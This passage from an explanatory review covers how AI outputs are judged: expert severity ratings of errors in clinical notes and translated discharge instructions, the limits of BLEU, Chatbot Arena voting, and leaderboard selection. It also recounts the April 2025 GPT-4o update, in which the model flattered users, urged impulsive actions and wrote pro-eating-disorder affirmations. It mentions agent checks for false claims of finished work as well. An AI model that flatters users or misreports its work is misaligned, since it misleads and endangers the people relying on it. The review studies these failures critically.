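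Other harms fall on people who take no part in the evaluation. Another example in OpenAI's Spec is a user who uploads a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should comply, assuming the user has the right to share the file. Even if that assumption is wrong, the spreadsheet can be accurate and the user satisfied, because nobody asks the former students. OpenAI says it may deal with misuse through monitoring and other measures outside the model, because the model often lacks the context to decide. A benchmark that grades one response at a time also lacks that context, and it can't detect harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

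## Expert reviews of harmful errors in summaries and translations

Expert reviews are best developed in medicine, where specialists can judge what would happen to a patient who relied on a bad summary or translation. Most annotation studies do not assess this. In a typical expert review, doctors or professional translators compare a model's output with a real or realistic document, mark what the model added, left out or distorted, and rate how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

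### How severity scales work

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate translations of the written advice that families take home from a children's hospital. Professional translators gave the scores, and paediatricians decided the cases where the translators were unsure of the clinical effect. Scores of 1 to 3 count as "clinically impactful". The table paraphrases some of the paper's examples.

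| Score | Original | Error in the translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: harms the patient | Check that the nasogastric tube is in the right place before each feed | "Test tube" for "nasogastric tube" |
| 2: impairs care | Expect changes in sensation after surgery | "Changes in poetry" |
| 3: delays care | Call the cardiologist about limping | An unintelligible word for "limping" |
| 4: unclear effect | Call the doctor about lethargy | "Excessive sleeping" |
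| 5: no effect | Call the orthopaedic resident on call | "On call" is missing |

Under MQM, "test tube" and "poetry" would probably both be major mistranslations and cost five points each. The severity scale separates them.

An error can also be large without being dangerous. In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (2023), one summary gave the wrong number of trials, but the experts did not think this could harm anyone.

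Some scales also account for how many people an error could affect. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, adapted theirs from the safety assessment of medical devices. The lowest of its five levels covers inconvenience or a minor injury to one patient who soon recovers, and the highest covers the deaths of several patients. The researchers combine this level with the error's likelihood to estimate overall risk.

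Experts may disagree about what counts as harm. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) had two raters assess medical answers in Hausa. They agreed well on clinical correctness (a kappa of 0.70) but poorly on harm (0.22), even though their harm verdicts matched 82.8% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were about unintelligible or evasive answers to emergencies. One rater looked for harmful content, while the other counted failing to give urgent advice to a person in danger as harm. The study adopted the second definition.

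### One missing "not"

Suppose a translation of a 200-word leaflet matches the professional reference word for word, except that it leaves out "not" from "You should not stop the antibiotics when the fever goes."

All 199 remaining words appear in the reference. Only one of the translation's two-word sequences, two of its three-word sequences and three of its four-word sequences do not. BLEU also applies a small penalty for being one word short, so the score is

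0.995 × (199/199 × 197/198 × 195/197 × 193/196)^(1/4) = 0.987

or 98.7 out of 100. A second translation keeps "not" but says "medicine" at one point where the reference says "medication". It also scores 98.7. BLEU registers both changes but can't tell that one is harmless and the other tells parents to end the treatment early.

### Errors in clinical notes

Models make this kind of error in practice. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of consultations, most of them mock primary care appointments. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare prompts and workflows. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each of the 450 notes against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

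| Type of error | Sentences checked | Sentences with errors | Major errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination (not supported by the transcript) | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

Hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of major errors. Omissions are also harder for a doctor to catch when signing a note, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

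About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, in which the note contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Most of these were in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for colleagues and patients.

The 1.47% hallucination rate is per sentence. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if hallucinations occurred at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one.

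Changes to the prompt had a large effect on the number of errors. A version with detailed style rules, such as including all important negative findings, reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from four to one across 25 notes. Asking the model to extract a list of facts first resulted in 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions.

The best versions made fewer errors per note than an earlier study had found in notes written by people, and Asgari and colleagues describe such rates as "sub-human". In their own, less favourable comparison, the model's notes had slightly fewer hallucinations than clinicians' notes but more omissions. The researchers also refined their prompts on a small set of consultations, so the improvement may not fully carry over to new patients. They all worked for Tortus AI, which was developing a product of this kind.

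*One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial products drafted from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. The audit collected 13,678 possible errors, kept the 5,898 that seemed important enough, and had two AI models try to refute each one. That left 618 errors, with at least one in 31.3% of notes. Many concerned allergies or medication. Some notes contained an invented patient identity, and others recorded a physical examination during a telephone consultation.

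Omissions made up 23% of these errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits and 90% in Asgari and colleagues' study. *One note in three* argues that differences in how auditors count could explain gaps this large. Its own count depends on AI models, which may share blind spots with the products they check.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 medical summarisation studies whose reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 studies analysed the risk to patients.

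### When doctors like both versions equally

Even doctors can show no clear preference between summaries that differ in their errors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. They rated both kinds about equally for overall quality and showed no clear preference.

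Yet the model's summaries averaged 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 for the physicians'. They also scored higher for overall potential harm, at 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. Individual errors were equally harmful on average, so the model's summaries were probably riskier because they contained more of them. Serious harm was unlikely in either case. Only one summary, written by the model, scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible.

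The model's summaries were more concise and coherent but less complete. A reward model trained on these physicians' preferences would have learned little about which summary had fewer errors.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found a similar pattern at a Dutch hospital, where eight clinicians compared 292 pairs. Both kinds of summary had a median total of 14 out of 15 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. But the two clinicians reviewing each summary both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's outright. In the total scores, the model's greater conciseness had made up for missing information.

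In an earlier study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians rated patient safety directly, giving the model's notes 4.06 out of 5 and the physicians' notes 4.50.

### Patient instructions by language

The risk from translated instructions depends heavily on the language. Martos and colleagues split 34 real sets of discharge instructions into 148 sections, and translators scored machine and professional versions without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of sections with a clinically impactful error.

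| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The machine was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system. The hospital had chosen it over a language model, partly because staff worried about hallucinations. These results therefore don't measure the risk from a preference-optimised model, but they show that professional translations can contain dangerous errors.

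In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 20 texts in six languages. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers compared its translations with a professional's and with ChatGPT-4o translations that a professional had corrected. ChatGPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali on every measure they rated, including risk of harm. In Armenian, overall quality averaged 2.4 out of 5 for ChatGPT-4o, 3.6 for the professional and 3.9 for the corrected version.

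Evaluators rated ChatGPT-4o's Bengali translation as highly as the professional's, but preferred it only 22% of the time and chose the corrected version 54% of the time. Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024) reports a similar split in an earlier study, where machine translations into Portuguese performed comparably to professional ones but people preferred the professional versions. People can therefore judge a translation more harshly, as well as more leniently, when choosing between versions than when rating them.

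Correcting ChatGPT-4o's output took 7 minutes per text on average, compared with 17 minutes for translating from scratch. Armenian corrections took 11 minutes, presumably because there was more to fix. Somali corrections took only 4 minutes, although the uncorrected translations were also poor. The corrected Somali versions scored below the professional translations on accuracy and fluency, so the editors may have left too many errors in place.

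Results for Spanish were again much better in Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. Two physicians and two medical interpreters reviewed 100 real instructions translated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average severity score was 5.0, the safest possible. One reviewer objected to the phrase used for "concussion", but the team decided it was an acceptable regional variant.

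Translation tools with similar average scores can carry different risks. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Their overall average scores were 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50, which did not differ significantly. But translators found potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate, and none in ChatGPT-4's.

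That result is uncertain because each tool produced only 12 translations, from four texts. If 22% of a tool's translations were harmful, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of producing 12 safe ones. For 100 safe translations, as in the Spanish study, a harmful rate of 3% would give the same chance. Even a 3% rate could mean thousands of harmful instructions a year in a large hospital system.

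### Whether automatic scores find the dangerous errors

Few reviews use both experts and automatic metrics to score the same outputs. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) used both to score three commercial models' translations of Galen, an ancient Greek physician. Specialists marked errors using a version of the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. The automatic scores correlated moderately with the specialists' judgements, and only for a text whose translations varied widely in quality.

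All three models failed catastrophically on passages where more than 30% of the technical terms were rare, so experts could use a simple count of rare terms to decide which passages to check first.

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) compared how closely metrics for radiology reports matched clinical judgements of which errors matter. BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference, averaged 24, while RadFact, which uses a language model, averaged 68. A language model may therefore be a better first check, though clinicians still have to establish which errors matter.

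*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) uses automatic metrics in place of bilingual experts, and argues that the metrics are especially valuable for languages where such experts are scarce. These languages do need an alternative to expert review, but they are often the ones in which translations are most dangerous and researchers have the least evidence that the metrics work.

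### Summaries that claim more than the study found

A summary can mislead by broadening a study's conclusion, even if it invents no facts and leaves out no whole sentence. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping the limits on whom a conclusion covers, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

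One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at one of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment option for these patients, but omitted the doses and the 26-week period.

The table shows the share of texts with a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and some of the models' summaries of them.

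| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models broaden conclusions more often. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in the prompt may have made inaccurate summaries more likely, but they did not test this. Setting the temperature (the randomness of the output) to zero made overly broad conclusions less common in the models whose temperature they could control.

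They also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models, but this ratio overstates how much more often they drew one. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for instance, the same odds ratio would imply that about 76% of the models' did, roughly twice the share.

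The study measures changes in wording but does not assess the harm they could cause. It counts changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" as broadening a conclusion, although few doctors would treat a patient differently because of it. Omitting the dose or the type of patient could matter much more. Rating the clinical severity of each change would show how many of these summaries are dangerous.

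### Is preference optimisation to blame?

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that RLHF may encourage overgeneralisation, because evaluators may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to cautious ones. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding about assertive wording. In further support, Peters and Chin-Yee note that ChatGPT-4.5, then only a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. But its preview status is weak evidence of how much preference optimisation it had received.

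The Claude models do not fit this explanation well, because Anthropic also trains them on preferences, yet their summaries were not significantly more likely than the original abstracts to contain broad conclusions. If preference optimisation does make models' conclusions broader, the effect must depend on which preferences developers use and what else they do in training.

The clinical reviews can't settle the question because they tested only finished models, not versions from before preference optimisation. Most of those models are also much less capable than current ones, which may make fewer errors. In Williams, Bains and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), 33% of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, compared with 10% of GPT-3.5's. In a direct test, clinicians would compare notes written by the same model before and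 after preference optimisation, rate the severity of the errors and choose the note they preferred.

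## Public votes, incidents and user studies of deployed assistants

People who ask an assistant for advice at home usually have nothing to check the answer against, whereas a doctor reviewing a discharge summary can check it against the patient's record. Home users often rate the answer with a single click, and companies use these clicks to rank, choose and train models.

### From a vote to a score

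Chatbot Arena, the best-known source of public votes on chatbot answers, began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena, and announced its current name, Arena, on 28 January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or for a tie.

The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, but it estimates one strength for each model rather than one for each answer. On the site's scale,

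P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time. With a ten-point lead, it should win about 51% of the time, so two models several places apart on the leaderboard can be almost equally popular.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site cleans its vote data by limiting how often very common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, and votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

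In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into battles. In the resulting votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

Cleaning the votes makes them a better record of what people liked, but it doesn't show whether a voter knew the right answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

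Surge AI, a company that sells human annotation, rechecked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters had preferred an answer that invented a detail about what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Examples like this are more convincing than the percentage. Two people choosing between two answers at random would disagree only half the time, so 52% is suspiciously high unless ties explain part of it. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are poor.

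### What style control removes

In 2024 the site's operators began to estimate how much of a model's score came from the look of its answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in style to the regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ · style difference)

The regression estimates γ, the effect of style, from the same votes as the models' strengths. For length, the style difference is

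(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The method divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. It also counts headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect.

With these effects removed, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

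Like the length correction in AlpacaEval, style control can remove credit for a real improvement, for example when a longer answer explains each step of a reasoning problem. Li and colleagues proposed randomised trials to separate real improvements from style. In August 2025, Arena left style control off by default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

Arena later added emojis and tone to its analysis, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the tone of responses from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. These comparisons are observational too, so the very positive responses may sometimes have been better in other ways.

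The style-control regression contains no measure of accuracy, so votes that a model wins with plausible false statements still raise its score.

### Picking the best of many private versions

Companies can test unreleased models on the site under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about two million battles and traced the anonymous models that appeared between January and March 2025. They attributed 27 to Meta, before its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google. Meta had tested another 16 on the leaderboard for images. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

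A company that tests many versions and releases the highest scorer benefits partly from luck, since every score contains some random error and the error in the top score is likely to be favourable. It also benefits because the versions really differ, and the company finds the one that voters like most.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's operators object in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes among versions. They report that their own simulation, which started from real votes, put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

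A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. A score based on 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard deviation of about six points from chance alone, so the highest of 50 such scores would on average be about 14 points too high. If a model keeps its original 3,000 votes and collects 9,000 new ones, an 11-point advantage due to chance shrinks to about three points.

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance would often produce a gap of 17. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. This gap looks more like a real difference, although the margins of error still overlapped slightly.

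Arena argues that finding a company's best model is a useful service and that any lasting gain must come from a better model. This is true only if "better" means more popular with Arena's voters. Suppose a company has 20 equally accurate versions of a model, some more flattering than others. Choosing the one with the most votes is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with the vote as the proxy score. New votes would confirm that people like the chosen version, so they wouldn't correct this kind of selection.

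Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could use it, and that it had helped Cohere, where several of the researchers work, to test nine unreleased models. In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this skipped the main objection, that companies could try dozens of models and quietly drop the ones they didn't release.

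### Who gets the prompts and votes

Companies also learn from the site, because every battle sends them a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, and that proprietary models together had received 61.4%.

Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that publish their weights but not everything else, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

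To test how useful the data are for training, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures of equal size. They used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, whose prompts come from the site. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
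| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while knowledge as measured by MMLU stayed flat or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard. Arena answers that no person voted in the experiment, which does limit what it shows about Arena scores. MMLU is also a weak comparison, because a model could get better at conversation in general without knowing more facts, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect that. A better test would use human judges and a different set of conversations.

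The mix of prompts also changes, with the share in languages other than English rising from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. If an older model among them was good at Russian, it would have gained nothing from the growing number of Russian prompts, and its score would reflect how it did with earlier users.

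### The Llama 4 model that people ranked and the one they got

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version was optimised for conversation and was not the one Meta had made available. In an example given by Surge AI, the model was asked what time it was and replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but never answered the question.

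Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. But readers were not told that the scored model differed from the one they could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

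The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025), which also warns that the gaps between scores were often marginal. The fall of 30 places may therefore have mattered less to users than it suggests. The experimental version also lost ground when Arena controlled for tone and emojis, so these probably accounted for part of its appeal.

The episode is the clearest public case of a company tuning a model to win votes. It doesn't show the effect of the tuning alone, because Meta did not publish how the two versions differed. No one tested whether the popular version gave worse information.

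### The rules since then

Arena changed some of its rules after these disputes. Since September 2025 it has marked a score as preliminary if people voted on the model before its release, and it keeps the mark until enough new votes arrive. Its original plan covered only companies that had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current policy. A company that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must do so within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can test the model again. The Maverick substitution would have broken these rules. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles.

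Companies may still test several private versions, and Arena still sends them those results privately. Readers can be more confident that the ranked model is the one the company released, but they cannot tell how many others it tried first.

### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

Votes inside a product can affect a model's training, whereas votes on a public site affect the company's reputation. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version became sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

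In one dangerous example reported in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

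An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the frank answer wins by 1.04 to 0.88. If its weight is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 1.15 to 1.10, and training starts to favour flattery, even if nobody meant to reward it and each signal looks sensible by itself.

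OpenAI had several chances to notice before the launch.

| Check before launch | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

Some of the expert testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, but none had named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

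The launch finished on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's two accounts give slightly different explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second adds that there may have been no single cause. It mentions fresher data and says that the memory feature sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed.

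Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers test models early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and train models with more emphasis on long-term satisfaction. These promised process changes would help guard against a repeat of April 2025, but separate measurements are needed to show whether later models flatter people less.

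### What flattery does to the person who likes it

The user trial failed because it measured whether people liked the model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both liking and later attitudes in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In two preregistered experiments, 1,604 participants received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers about a conflict with someone else. In one of the experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model.

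Participants who received the sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on their ratings would therefore teach it to be more sycophantic.

Some participants may have been in the right, so more confidence could be justified in individual cases. Random assignment addresses this because both groups should have included about the same number of people who were at fault. But the experiments measured what people intended to do, and people don't always act on their intentions.

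A related weakness is going along with questions that make no sense. In 2026, Arena tested more than 80 models with BullshitBench, a set of questions built on nonsensical premises. The share of answers that clearly objected ranged from 2% to 91% across models. A low share isn't proof of sycophancy, because a model may fail to detect the nonsense. Still, the highest scores show that current training doesn't inevitably produce models that answer everything agreeably.

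### Watching what users do next

In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks of several steps. Instead of asking users what they like, it records what they do. Its signals include whether the user downloads the finished file, expresses disapproval or has to try again. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which checks for unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished work.

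Behavioural signals also need interpreting. One of Arena's signals measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it. A model therefore earned no credit for getting everything right the first time, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to pass. In September 2026, Arena changed the formula to count every turn it can judge.

For a translation or a summary, the equivalent measure is how much someone changes it before using it. This is more informative than a vote from a person who can't read the source language or hasn't read the document. But light editing can mean a good draft or a hurried editor, as Brewster and colleagues' study suggests. The poor Somali translations in that study were corrected quickly, so a hospital that tracked only editing time would have wrongly concluded that they were good.
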